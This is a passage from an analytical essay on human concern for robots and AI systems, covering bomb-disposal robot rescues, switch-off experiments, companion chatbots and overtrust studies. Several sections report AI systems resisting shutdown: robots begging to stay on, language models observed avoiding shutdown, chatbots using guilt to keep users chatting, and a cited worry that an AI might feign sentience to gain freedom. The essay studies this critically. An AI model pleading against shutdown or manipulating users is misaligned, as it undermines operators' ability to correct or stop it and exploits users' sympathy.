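where n is the number of jobs the crew must do by hand before a replacement arrives, c is the value of the cargo, and wW is the robot's loss, weighted as before. The person should go if the total is above 100.

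A crew member who cares nothing for the robot will still go out to retrieve it if they would otherwise have to do even one job by hand, because leaving it means a loss of 50 + 85 = 135. A crew member with a spare robot in the truck would have no jobs to do by hand (n = 0), but will also go if their concern for the robot, wW, is 60, because leaving it then means a loss of 50 + 60 = 110. Video would not show which reason each person had, since both walk out to the package and come back with a robot.

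To separate the motives, an observer would need to know what happens when the circumstances change.

| Motive | What should stop the rescue |
|---|---|
| The robot's price | It is beyond repair |
| Its cargo | Somebody has already unloaded it |
| The need to have it tomorrow | A spare is ready |
| Loyalty to one's own side | It belongs to the enemy |
| Sympathy for the robot | None of these |

The clearest evidence that concern for a robot leads people to take risks would be a case where someone took a serious risk to retrieve an empty, worthless wreck when a spare robot was ready. Even then, an army might want the wreck back so that the enemy couldn't study it. Asking people why they acted would help, but they can have several motives and may prefer to report the most respectable one.

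Carpenter's interviews include a clear example of people going into danger for a robot. Jeremy, an Army team leader, said that a robot may lose its connection or get stuck, and then "you may have to go down there and retrieve it". The tubing that crews use to set off a charge can also get tangled in the robot, so someone has to walk out. He described these trips as a technical problem and mentioned no feelings for the robot. Better radios and tracks would prevent more of these trips than advice about attachment.

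### Has sympathy put anyone in danger?

None of these reports documents a person endangered by sympathy for a robot. Jeremy and the Ukrainian civilians faced real danger, but Jeremy had practical reasons, and the civilians' motives are unknown or disputed. The colonel seems to have acted out of sympathy, but his decision endangered nobody. The closest case is Fraune's mention of squads that hesitated to send their robots into dangerous territory, but Fraune reports no resulting injuries, and the crews Carpenter interviewed denied that attachment affected their decisions.

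The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if Carpenter's 23 participants had been a random sample and had all truthfully said they had never taken a risk out of sympathy, up to 12% of bomb-disposal personnel could still have done so (at 95% confidence). An accident report may record where a person was standing but not what they felt about the robot, and investigators can't ask someone who died fetching a robot why they did it. Rare cases could also be easy to miss. If sympathy led someone to take a serious risk on one robot run in 10,000, Ukraine would have had about three such cases in October 2026, and anyone watching a video of one would probably have assumed that the army needed the robot back.

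## Agents that ask not to be switched off

The robots in the field reports got stuck or blew up, and people decided for themselves whether to help. Other robots and some chatbots ask to be left on. Concern for the agent then conflicts directly with a person's control over it, because switching a machine off is often the surest way to stop it from doing harm.

### Hesitating at the switch

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot gave either clever or poor suggestions, and either asked politely to make them or insisted that it was its turn. Participants had read that they would have to switch the robot off after the game and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told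 them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. The table gives the average number of seconds from the experimenter's instruction until it was fully off.

| Robot's suggestions | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clever | 34.5 | 15.3 |
| Poor | 17.7 | 11.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.048 for cleverness and 0.015 for agreeableness), but the groups had only eight or eleven people each, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results.

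They interpret the hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed partly alive. They argue that people were returning a favour to a helpful partner, and that sparing the robot makes sense as a favour only if switching it off would harm it. But they report no direct rating of how alive the robot seemed. The measured hesitation also included the time the robot spent begging, so people may have listened for longer to a robot whose earlier remarks had been worth hearing. Because every robot begged, the experiment can't show what difference the begging made.

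The extra 23 seconds did no harm in a laboratory, but a faulty trading program that placed ten orders a second would place nearly 230 in that time.

### A robot that objects

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that stayed silent. Each of 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with a Nao robot. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with the others. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half the sessions, Nao answered, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not brighten up again.

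Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot ask not to be switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. The robot's earlier friendliness made no significant difference to the decision (p = 0.24). The difference between the two groups is good evidence that a plea can change what people do, but leaving the robot on had no downside for them, so even very slight concern for it would have been enough.

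The 14 people who left it on explained why, and some gave more than one reason.

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Feeling sorry for the robot | 8 |
| Not wanting to act against its will | 6 |
| Having a free choice | 3 |
| Curiosity about whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| Fear of doing something wrong | 2 |
| Surprise | 1 |

By their own account, at most eight of the 43 people who heard the plea (19%) left the robot on out of sympathy. Respecting the robot's will is a different motive, because a person can follow someone's wishes about their own body without pitying them. The formula for concern does not include this motive, which is also close to treating the plea as an instruction.

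Hesitation seems to be a poor measure of sympathy here. Among people who heard the objection and switched the robot off anyway, those with the task-focused robot waited 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 for those with the friendly one, even though people liked the task-focused robot less. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from a task-focused robot surprised people, who needed time to make sense of it. The waits varied so much (a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds) that a few very slow people may account for much of the gap. Still, the result weakens the argument that the long waits with iCat showed that people cared about it.

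Some people may also have left the robot on because they didn't think anyone had told them to switch it off. When asked how the offer to switch it off had sounded, on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), participants gave an average of 2.9.

### When a person has given the order

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) removed this ambiguity in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*. Before the session began, they told 106 students in Hungary to turn Nao off after finishing a task with it. As each student was about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five students (33%) didn't turn it off. This share did not differ significantly between students who had worked as the robot's equal, as its supervisor or independently of it.

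The researchers counted any student who said they didn't want to turn the robot off or didn't know what to do. They write that students asked the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, for further directions. The experimenter assured those who were unsure that turning it off was safe and wouldn't harm the robot. Participants then turned it off "either way", according to the description of the procedure. So these students did not exactly side with the robot against the experimenter. Asking a supervisor about an unexpected event is sensible, and an employer might well want it.

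Students who felt more tension about the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. This is limited evidence about motive, because two of the four questions about tension asked whether the student had been unsure about turning Nao off and had found it hard to choose between the robot and the experimenter. Answers to these questions partly restate the behaviour they are supposed to explain. In the interviews, 51 students mentioned surprise and 27 mentioned uncertainty. The researchers' list of 14 kinds of reaction does not include pity. Őrsi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the students who left the robot on were too shocked to act or were obeying a frightened agent.

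Nobody spared iCat, which would lose its memory forever, while a third of the students at least hesitated to switch off a Nao that said it was afraid of the dark. If sympathy for the robot's loss were the main motive, more people should have spared iCat. iCat's participants had read about the memory loss in advance, so the begging may have surprised them less. They also received the order to switch it off at the moment they had to act, with no experimenter in the room to consult. But the studies differed in many other ways, and with 38 people, a true refusal rate of up to about 8% could still have produced no refusals.

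### How a robot goes limp

Shutting down a robot can upset people even if it doesn't speak. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were following their work. A researcher then asked them to turn the arm off to prevent overheating. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

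Of the 20 students who saw the collapse, 17 described it in terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only three of the 20 who saw the arm fold up described it negatively, and most said it was going to sleep or returning to its place. Some of this language may be figurative, since people also say that a battery has died, but 11 students called the collapse sad, strange or otherwise unpleasant.

The students who saw the gentler movement also rated the arm as more alive (3.09 against 2.68 on a five-point scale) and more intelligent. So a robot can seem more alive but be less upsetting to switch off, presumably because sleep does it no harm. This is useful for designers who want people to feel comfortable using the switch, although a slow fold would be unsuitable for an emergency stop.

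The students reacted after they had pressed the button, so their distress couldn't have stopped them. Nobody has shown that people who watch a robot collapse are slower to switch it off the next day.

### Chatbots that plead

A chatbot that pleads not to be switched off doesn't necessarily have feelings. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), researchers have repeatedly observed language models avoiding shutdown, and discuss this as a by-product of pursuing tasks, because a model can't complete a task after someone has shut it down. Models can also learn the behaviour from training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test of whether a fine-tuned model resists shutdown. The test counts pleading, bargaining, playing on the user's guilt and asking the user to campaign against the decision as resistance. Sentimentality about the shutdown doesn't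 count by itself, but a real attempt to prevent it counts even if the model is polite.

Companies may have a commercial reason to let a chatbot plead. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), the researcher De Freitas points out that companies whose apps make money from engagement are tempted to exploit the moment when a user says goodbye. He and his colleagues found six kinds of tactic for doing this in conversations from six popular companion apps.

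*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) also describes how people responded to such messages. Many kept talking out of politeness. When chatbots used the tactic the researchers call emotional neglect, people were polite in 54% of cases and pushed back in 21%. When a chatbot asked one participant whether they cared about it at all and said it feared being alone again, the participant replied, "You have been more than enough." Another person told a chatbot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". These people lost at most a few minutes, and leaving a chat doesn't switch anything off. The polite replies look more like a social habit than a belief that the chatbot would suffer.

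People will also give up a little money to spare a chatbot. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 people in the United States played three rounds of a game with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In each round they could earn a small bonus by harming the model or turn the bonus down. The model's reply was a vivid description of suffering if they harmed it and a thank-you if they refused. On average, they turned down the bonus in 1.6 of the three rounds, although they were generally sceptical that AI can suffer. They also became less willing to harm the model in later interactions, as one would expect if harming a machine leads people to see more pain in it.

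The game makes people pay for their choice, which the switch-off experiments with robots did not. But people may have paid partly for relief from reading something unpleasant. A comparison in which a character in a story says the same words would help rule this out.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people will pay to keep a chatbot running. The amount they paid would be hard to interpret, since someone who pays $20 for another month may just find the chatbot useful. Researchers could instead ask people to pay to keep a chatbot running even though they could never talk to it again.

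### Lemoine's job and the GPT-4o protests

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, took a much larger risk. In 2022 he came to believe that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was a person. He published a transcript in which its answers compared being turned off to death. He brought in a lawyer to represent LaMDA and argued that Google should get the model's consent before experimenting on it. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaching confidentiality, and he wrote publicly that he might soon be fired. The company dismissed him in July and called his claims wholly unfounded.

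Lemoine gave LaMDA's interests as his reason, and said that his belief in its personhood came from his religious convictions, not from a scientific test. He is the clearest example of someone knowingly risking a serious loss for a software agent. But this is a single case, and he campaigned more for LaMDA's consent and recognition than for keeping it switched on. It shows that such concern can occur, even in someone with privileged access to the system.

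Many more people protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but they risked less. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers within days after users complained, and withdrew it again in February 2026 despite further protests. Some users said they were losing a friend or a partner, while others preferred the model for writing or other work. They spent time on the campaign, and some paid for a subscription, but they got continued access in return. People can grieve intensely for a lost companion without being concerned about what happens to it, so the protests are weak evidence that users were defending the model for its own sake. But they show that users' attachment can change a company's decision about when to retire a model.

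### Weakness or precaution?

Bartneck later argued against sparing robots that beg, saying in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* that "the robots of today do not care" and have no intelligence that would justify leaving them on. On this view, reluctance to switch them off is a mistake that a persuasive agent could exploit. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, warns that an AI system with bad goals might convince people that it is sentient in order to gain freedom and power. He says people who believe this might also oppose safety measures, for example by calling them brainwashing.

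The switch-off experiments give this worry some support. One frightened outburst from Nao raised the share of people who left it on from 2% to 30%, and a capable chatbot could argue for hours and adapt its arguments to the listener. But the effect was largest when nobody had a clear duty to switch the machine off. The students in Hungary who had been given an order mostly followed it, and the others asked a human what to do.

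The case for precaution rests on uncertainty about whether AI systems are sentient. Caviola doubts that anyone will soon be able to tell for certain, and warns that wrongly dismissing sentient systems could allow suffering on an enormous scale. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system has an interest in continuing to run, and that shutting it down would do 1,000 units of harm if it does. The expected harm of shutting it down is 10 units, which justifies a precaution that does one unit of harm, but not leaving a faulty system running when that is expected to do 100.

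This argument depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the possible harm to the system is large enough, even a tiny chance that it is sentient will outweigh any ordinary drawback, but the same reasoning applies to the harm a dangerous system might do if it stays on. Even if a system is sentient, shutdown may not be bad for it. Caviola's examples of digital suffering include AIs working endlessly without relief, and switching those off might be a kindness.

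A plea not to be switched off should raise the estimated chance that a system has interests only if systems with interests are more likely to plead than systems without them. Suppose that chance is 2% before the plea, and that 90% of systems with interests would plead. If 60% of systems without interests would also plead, hearing a plea raises the chance only to 3%. If only 1% of systems without interests would plead, the chance rises to 65%. Current chatbots are closer to the first case, because task pursuit, training and commercial design can all produce pleas from systems that feel nothing.

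Some researchers already take precautions that require little effort and don't involve giving up control. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent pain, the researchers committed to using the weakest intervention that would produce a measurable response, where possible, and to avoiding needless repetition. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) included an experiment that involved harsh criticism of a model. The researchers considered dropping it but went ahead because they thought the knowledge might protect future systems. They noted that in one part of the study, the model could always avoid the unpleasant questions.

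As a further precaution, which participants didn't have with iCat, an operator can stop a chatbot and keep the files needed to run it again, usually for little more than the price of storage. The shutdown test in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* counts a model's request for a backup as resistance, which makes sense because a copy outside the operator's control could defeat the shutdown. A copy that the operator makes and keeps secure doesn't have this problem, and it lets the operator switch off a faulty agent at once and consider its plea afterwards.

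## What separates useful concern from harmful concern

In the 2021 trust game by Karpus and colleagues, two thirds of responders took everything from an AI that had trusted them, whereas people in the simulation by Wen and colleagues were reluctant to put a personified robot at risk. These results are compatible because Karpus and colleagues compared an AI with a human, while Wen and colleagues compared a personified robot with an ordinary one. Someone can treat a robot with a name better than one without and still treat both worse than a person. Nijssen and colleagues posed a dilemma that allowed both comparisons, and people were readier to sacrifice robots than humans but less ready to sacrifice an agent described in human-like terms.

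### Exploiting some machines and protecting others

A person could also behave in both ways with the same concern weight. Suppose w is 0.3. In the trust game, splitting the points costs the responder 30 points and gives the AI 70. But the responder may think 70 points are worth only 7 to the AI, because it has no use for them. Splitting is then worth 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points to the responder, so they keep everything. On a mission, the same person may imagine that a robot would lose 200 units if a bomb destroyed it. If there is a 30% chance of that, sparing the robot is worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 200 = 18 units to them, so they will do up to 18 units of extra work to spare it. They still won't inspect the package themselves, because that costs 85 units more than sending the robot.

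People may also expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to return the favour, as Yasseri and colleagues suggest. This fits the results of the trust game, where responders expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human.

The settings differ in other ways too. Partners in the games were mostly anonymous, lost only points and played with each person once or for a few minutes. A robot on a mission has a body, can seem to suffer and may have worked with the same people for months. Only one of these differences, losing points versus suffering, has been tested well within a single study. Oudah and colleagues varied whether people read that a robot could feel pain.

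The evidence on the effect of a robot's body is less direct. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people took a robot's advice about equally often whether it stood in the room or appeared on a screen, but they tested trust rather than concern. Having a body doesn't prevent a robot from being exploited, since people sitting opposite Cozmo shared their coins in fewer than half the rounds. The evidence on shared history is also limited. Maalouly and colleagues found that people gave more after a conversation, but they had no comparison group that went without one. No one appears to have randomly assigned some people to work with a robot for months and others to meet it for an hour.

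### Too little concern and too much

In the package example, sending the robot costs 15 units on average and going in person costs 100. Suppose a team does 100 such jobs. If the team cares so little about the robot that rough handling raises the chance of losing it from 30% to 40%, it loses ten extra robots, which cost 500 units. Sending a person instead six times, out of too much concern for the robot, adds 6 × 85 = 510 units.

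On these invented figures the two mistakes are about equally bad, but a team would notice rough handling sooner because it produces regular bills. The six walks have an 89% chance of ending with nobody hurt, so a team could keep making them for years without seeing anything wrong.

Carelessness also has remedies that don't require anyone to feel sorry for a machine. If a crew has to pay for lost robots out of its own budget, even a member with w = 0 has a reason to charge the batteries. Concern does more good when no budget or supervisor gives people a reason to help, as when a stranger comes across a delivery robot stuck in the snow.

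### Shared gains and trade-offs

Suppose an action changes the person's payoff by s and the robot's by b, where b is positive. The person will act if

s + wb > 0

If s is positive, the person would have acted anyway. If s is negative, concern changes their decision once w is above −s/b, and they end up worse off. Concern for a robot should therefore do least harm where the robot's gain and the person's gain rise together. However, s is only an estimate. In a stag hunt, a person who is unsure whether the machine will cooperate may need some concern for it to commit to a plan that benefits both, but too much concern will keep them cooperating with a machine that rarely does the same.

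The best evidence that shared gains matter comes from comparing two games in the paper by Karpus and colleagues. People cooperated with an AI 6 percentage points less often than with a human in the stag hunt, and 41 points less often as responders in the trust game. But the study didn't vary how human the AI seemed, so it doesn't show how concern affects cooperation in either game. An experiment could test this by giving some people a personified AI partner and others a plain one, and having everyone play both games.

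The person who spares a robot may put someone else at risk rather than themselves, as when an officer holds a robot back and sends a soldier. If the officer counts the soldier's possible injury in full, they will hold the robot back only if wW is above 283, the same threshold as for someone going in person. If they count it at half, the threshold falls to 117. The experiments described so far mostly asked people to give up something of their own, so they provide little evidence about how people make this kind of decision for others.

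### Signs of feeling and signs of competence

A robot should attract concern if it seems to have feelings and trust if it seems able to plan. Oudah and colleagues' written statements remain the best evidence for this. Nijssen's research tentatively suggests that a single feature can raise concern while lowering trust. According to Innovation Origins, adults were more inclined to save a robot that looked human, but its human appearance made them distrust it when their own lives needed saving. The article gives no figures, so the size of either effect is unclear.

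A robot's displays of emotion can do harm even when no one takes a risk. In *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016), 21 people made a pretend omelette with three versions of a humanoid robot and then chose one for a job as a kitchen assistant. One version worked silently and dropped nothing. The second also worked silently, but it dropped a polystyrene egg and tried a different way of handing over the next one. The third dropped an egg too, but it talked, looked sorry, apologized and asked at the end whether it had got the job.

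In a study by Hamacher and colleagues, 15 people chose the robot that apologized, though working with it took about 50% longer, and six chose the one that made no mistakes. Nobody chose the silent robot that dropped an egg. Hamacher and colleagues also suggest that people may lie to an apologetic robot to avoid hurting its feelings. If a crew lied in its fault reports for the same reason, it could end up keeping a faulty robot.

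However, people may have chosen the talking robot for the practical information it gave and not out of sympathy. It asked whether they were ready for each egg, and one participant said the silent versions made them nervous about when to hold out a hand. Two of those who preferred the talking robot said they would reconsider if they were doing the job at work.

### Expendable and replaceable robots

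Protecting a robot does the most harm when the robot's job is to face danger in a person's place, because a person who takes a risk to rescue it defeats its purpose. Bomb-disposal crews seem to understand this, since in interviews they call their robots expendable, and they still send them into danger. But everyone interviewed worked in bomb disposal, so the interviews can't show whether knowing a robot's role reduces concern for it.

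Telling people that a robot's job is to take damage could either reduce or increase their concern for it. Wang and Krumhuber found that people attributed less emotion to robots with an economic purpose than to robots with a social one, so a description such as "hazard inspection unit" might reduce concern. But Ward and colleagues found that readers attributed more capacity for pain to a robot when someone harmed it. A robot that keeps coming back with burns and missing parts might therefore attract more sympathy than one that sweeps a warehouse. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same robot, telling only one group that its job is to take damage, and comparing how much each group protects it.

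The risk a person would take for a robot also depends on whether they think it can be restored. If they believe that a backup and a new body would restore 90% of what the robot stands to lose, the loss they imagine is a tenth as large. A person who would have taken the robot's place at wW = 283 would now do so only if wW, calculated for a permanent loss, were above 2,830.

This assumes that people accept the replacement as the same robot. The Roomba owners who didn't want to replace Spot evidently didn't see a new Roomba as Spot, and Brady disliked giving up a bomb-disposal robot whose quirks he knew. A permanent loss also doesn't always produce much concern, since people kept their coins after hearing that defeat would erase Cozmo's memory. None of these studies varied whether the robot was replaceable. A team that thinks every robot is replaceable may also handle its robots more roughly.

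### Hidden risks and little time

A crew can hear a robot whine, but they have to estimate a 2% chance of injury. As the earlier calculation showed, much less concern for the robot is enough to make someone take its place if they underestimate that chance. A deadline could make this mistake more likely by leaving no time to work out the risk.

Pressure might also increase anthropomorphism. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people attribute human qualities to machines by reflex and need mental effort to stop, so stress should make them do it more. If they are right, a crew in a hurry would see more of a mind in its robot than a crew at rest.

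Research on emergencies mostly measures whether people follow robots, so it doesn't test this idea. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes people in emergencies as tense and inattentive, and as reacting to a robot without considering how well it performs. An experimenter could test concern by having people decide whether to protect a robot, with or without a countdown, and with or without their own chance of loss shown on the screen.

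### Taking risks on a robot's advice

People can also endanger themselves by believing or obeying a robot, whether or not they care about its welfare. In *The robot made me do it*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues had 180 psychology students inflate 30 balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned a penny, but if a balloon burst, the student lost everything earned on it. Some students worked alone, some had the humanoid robot Pepper in the room giving only the instructions, and some had Pepper also urging them on, for example by asking why they had stopped pumping.

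By median, students with the encouraging robot pumped 1.23 times as much as students who worked alone and burst 1.38 times as many balloons. The robot that gave only instructions had no detectable effect. After a balloon burst, students who worked alone pumped about a fifth less, while those with the encouraging robot did not cut back.

But students with the encouraging robot also earned 1.20 times as much on average, and the odds explain why. A balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, so a student who planned to stop after n pumps could expect to earn

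n × (128 − n)/128 pence

Expected earnings per balloon are 23 pence for 30 pumps, 30 pence for 50 and 32 pence for 64, the best stopping point. The robot encouraged people who stopped before 50, so on average it gave good advice. The experiment shows that a robot can persuade people to take more risk, and the same persuasion would have cost them money if the balloons had been weaker.

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, studied a situation closer to physical danger. They let people see a robot at work, then used artificial smoke and fire alarms to test whether those people would follow it. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot led each volunteer to a conference room, sometimes after entering the wrong room and circling twice. When the alarm sounded, the volunteer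 opened the door and saw smoke and the robot, which pointed to an exit at the back of the building.

All 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, including the half who had watched it get lost. With only 13 people in that half, up to about 21% of people in general might still refuse. Following the robot was fairly sensible, because it pointed to a real exit and the smoke was in the hallway they had come through. Smaller follow-up tests provide better evidence of overtrust, because some volunteers obeyed even when the robot directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

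The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other reasons the researchers considered for why people followed the robot. Participants may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

Wagner describes an online experiment that gave a different result. Participants heard an alarm in a virtual building and could follow a robot to the right. In some versions they also saw a crowd running to the left. The robot either led them all the way or pointed them towards another robot.

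| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

Participants in the online experiment took account of the robot's mistakes and of what other people were doing. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in the smoke may not have done so because they felt they were in real danger, perhaps because frightened people shift responsibility onto the robot. But the online experiment also used a different building and a different robot, and no experimenter was nearby, so fear is only one possible explanation.

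Later studies use virtual reality to make an emergency feel real without endangering anyone. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a tour of virtual university buildings that ends in a fire or a shooting. The robot makes two obvious navigation errors before the emergency, then leads people away from marked exits. Because people might follow the robot only because the experiment seems to require it, the robot tells them earlier that they can leave by any exit, and has them choose one and lead the way out.

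*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, adds a group whose robot announces an emergency and then switches itself off, to show what people do without its advice. The paper also describes plans for a suit that delivers electrical stimulation, so that a simulated injury would hurt. It reports that participants took the simulated shooting seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier physical experiments, but gives no figures.

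In the missile experiments, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory (135 people) and 67% of the time online (423 people). In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right 72% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 54% of the time.

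These people had almost no way to discover that the robot was guessing. They never learned who had been right, and the robot agreed with them on six of the 12 trials. A robot as accurate as they were, with errors independent of theirs, would have agreed on about seven. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more. The result is worrying for anyone who gives soldiers an untested adviser, but a record of the robot's past accuracy might have changed the participants' behaviour.

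### Why correcting overtrust may leave concern in place

A person who overtrusts a robot overestimates how likely it is to be right, while someone who cares too much about it may know its error rate exactly. Telling people about the robot's faults should make those who overtrust it more careful, but it could make those who care too much about it more likely to take its place in a dangerous task.

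Suppose the robot inspects the package successfully with probability r, and somebody has to go in person if it fails. Sending the robot now costs 15 + 100(1 − r) units, plus the weighted loss to the robot, and the person will go instead if

0.3wW > 85 − 100(1 − r)

| Chance that the robot succeeds | Person goes if wW is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 283 |
| 80% | 217 |
| 50% | 117 |

The less useful the robot is, the less concern a person needs to feel for it before sparing it. If the robot feels nothing, sending it is still the better choice in all three cases.

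A robot's mistakes can also attract sympathy. Li and colleagues found that people comforted a chatbot after it made errors and complained about its working conditions. But mistakes usually reduce trust. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* cites research in which people trusted a robot's reliability less after it made mistakes. In the study reported in Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men talked with a Pepper robot that either gestured and nodded or stayed still. When the robot began to interrupt and argue illogically, its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half, and their trust in both versions fell sharply.

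People can like a clumsy assistant without believing what it says, so this finding may not conflict with the popularity of the apologetic kitchen robot. That robot dropped one egg and then corrected its method, while Pepper kept making errors throughout a conversation. People also chose the kitchen robot for a job, whereas the men in the Drexel study decided whether to take Pepper's advice.

Measures against excess concern may not reduce overtrust. In the online missile experiment, removing the face and voice made little difference. People reversed their answers 68% of the time when a humanoid disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots look authoritative, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, and avoid childish designs. People are unlikely to delay their escape out of concern for such a robot, but they may also follow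 it when it is wrong. He therefore argues that nobody should deploy an evacuation robot until its developers have shown that it will do no harm.

### Four ways to keep a robot expendable

The simplest measure is to describe the robot plainly. People gave less to a robot when told it could not feel pain than when told it could, but other descriptions have had weaker effects. Charlie's life story made little difference to how many people helped, and the descriptions that Wallkötter and colleagues tested had no effect once people met the robot. People waited as long to strike a toy after a story about a nameless "object" as after one about Frank, so a plain description should probably leave out the robot's adventures. Plain descriptions are easy to try, but crews can still name robots themselves.

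Second, designers can leave displays of pain and fear off machines that people may have to lose. The evidence for this measure is stronger, because far more people left the Nao robot on when it begged not to be switched off than when it stayed silent. A robot must still report its faults, but it can show "battery 10%" on a screen instead of whining. Movement that looks like suffering will be harder to avoid. The mine-clearing robot had no face, yet seeing it crawl on one leg was apparently enough to make the colonel stop the test. An engineer might program a badly damaged machine to stop and wait for orders, if it can still do its job that way.

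Teams can also set rules before a mission, when they can weigh the risks without a robot in trouble. A rule might forbid anyone to approach a package to retrieve a robot unless a person is aboard or a commander who can't see the robot has approved it. The commander needs to know what the robot is carrying and whether there is a spare, since both can justify a rescue. No experiment appears to have tested such a rule. Instructions do seem to affect what people do, because most of the Hungarian students told to switch Nao off either did so or asked for directions. But a rule written for the wrong situation could also prevent a sensible rescue.

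Training might make the rule easier to follow. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes a project in which people practise sorting casualties with a robot teammate in a simulated emergency. The project aims to show whether the technology helps people learn, and also examines psychological effects. Crews that use expendable robots could practise carrying on after losing one.

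Training with a single robot might backfire, since people who imagined repairing a robot thought it was more capable of feeling pleasure. Rotating the robots would limit this effect, but operators would then know less about each machine's faults.

### What a plain rescue robot may cost

Making a robot seem less human may make people outside its team less willing to help others. *When Robots Come to Our Rescue* (Huang and Chen, 2019) reports six studies of how people react to news of robots doing disaster relief. In one, people who read about robots helping after an earthquake rated how inspired they felt at 4.03 on average, compared with 5.30 for those who read about a human team. In two others, which used real donation drives, people gave fewer books after reading about robot rescuers than after reading about human ones, and less clothing after reading about robots that seemed to lack autonomy.

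Huang and Chen at first put this down to robots' lack of autonomy, and later work added courage as an explanation. In *Why We See Rescue Robots as Helpers, Not Heroes* (Zulkey, 2023), Huang explains that people admire a firefighter who could have stayed away and might die, while a robot goes where someone sends it and has no life to lose. The article reports that robots seem more courageous when people see them as more human and vulnerable, and Huang advises designers to consider humanizing them.

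That advice conflicts with the case for plain machines. Describing a robot as vulnerable and as choosing to enter a fire may inspire the public to give, but it may also make the robot's crew reluctant to send it in. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because plain descriptions scored only slightly lower than no description. Readers who were told that robots can't act independently felt about as inspired (3.83) as readers who were told nothing about the robots' independence (4.03). In another study, the average was 4.43 when the robots were called subordinates, 4.62 when they were given no description, and 5.26 when they were called partners.

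The public and the crew also don't need the same account of a robot's work. In an article for the University of Macau, Chen and Huang suggest that journalists put human workers at the centre of their reports and emphasize how efficient the robots are. For example, a report could show the operators who spent the night searching the rubble, without giving the robot a personality.

In contrast, Xu, Wang and colleagues found in three studies with 582 people that gratitude to a robot could make people more helpful. In their field experiment, people whom a robot had helped became more helpful to that robot and to humans who had not helped them, but not to other robots. These people had received help themselves, whereas Huang and Chen's participants had read about strangers being helped. Both results could be correct. If so, a rescue robot might make the people it rescues more generous but make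 people who read about the rescue less generous.

Some readers may also have given less because they thought the robots were handling the problem. Zulkey reports that people saw less need for human contributions after reading about robot help. That belief is reasonable for the disaster itself, but it explains less well why people gave less to unrelated drives.

### Tools, one-way bonds and selective attachment

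In the 2010 chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should treat robots as tools they own. She worries that people will give machines the time and care they could give one another, and that makers and owners will shift their responsibility onto the machines. She has also proposed backing up robots' memories and mass-producing their bodies, so that nobody would have to choose between saving a robot and saving a person from a burning building.

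This is sound advice for bomb-disposal robots, though the crews show that people can grow fond of a tool while knowing that it is one. Bryson's position is harder to defend for a machine that might have feelings. She answers that people should avoid building machines to which they would owe anything. That works only if builders can recognise such a machine, and Caviola doubts that anyone will be able to do so soon.

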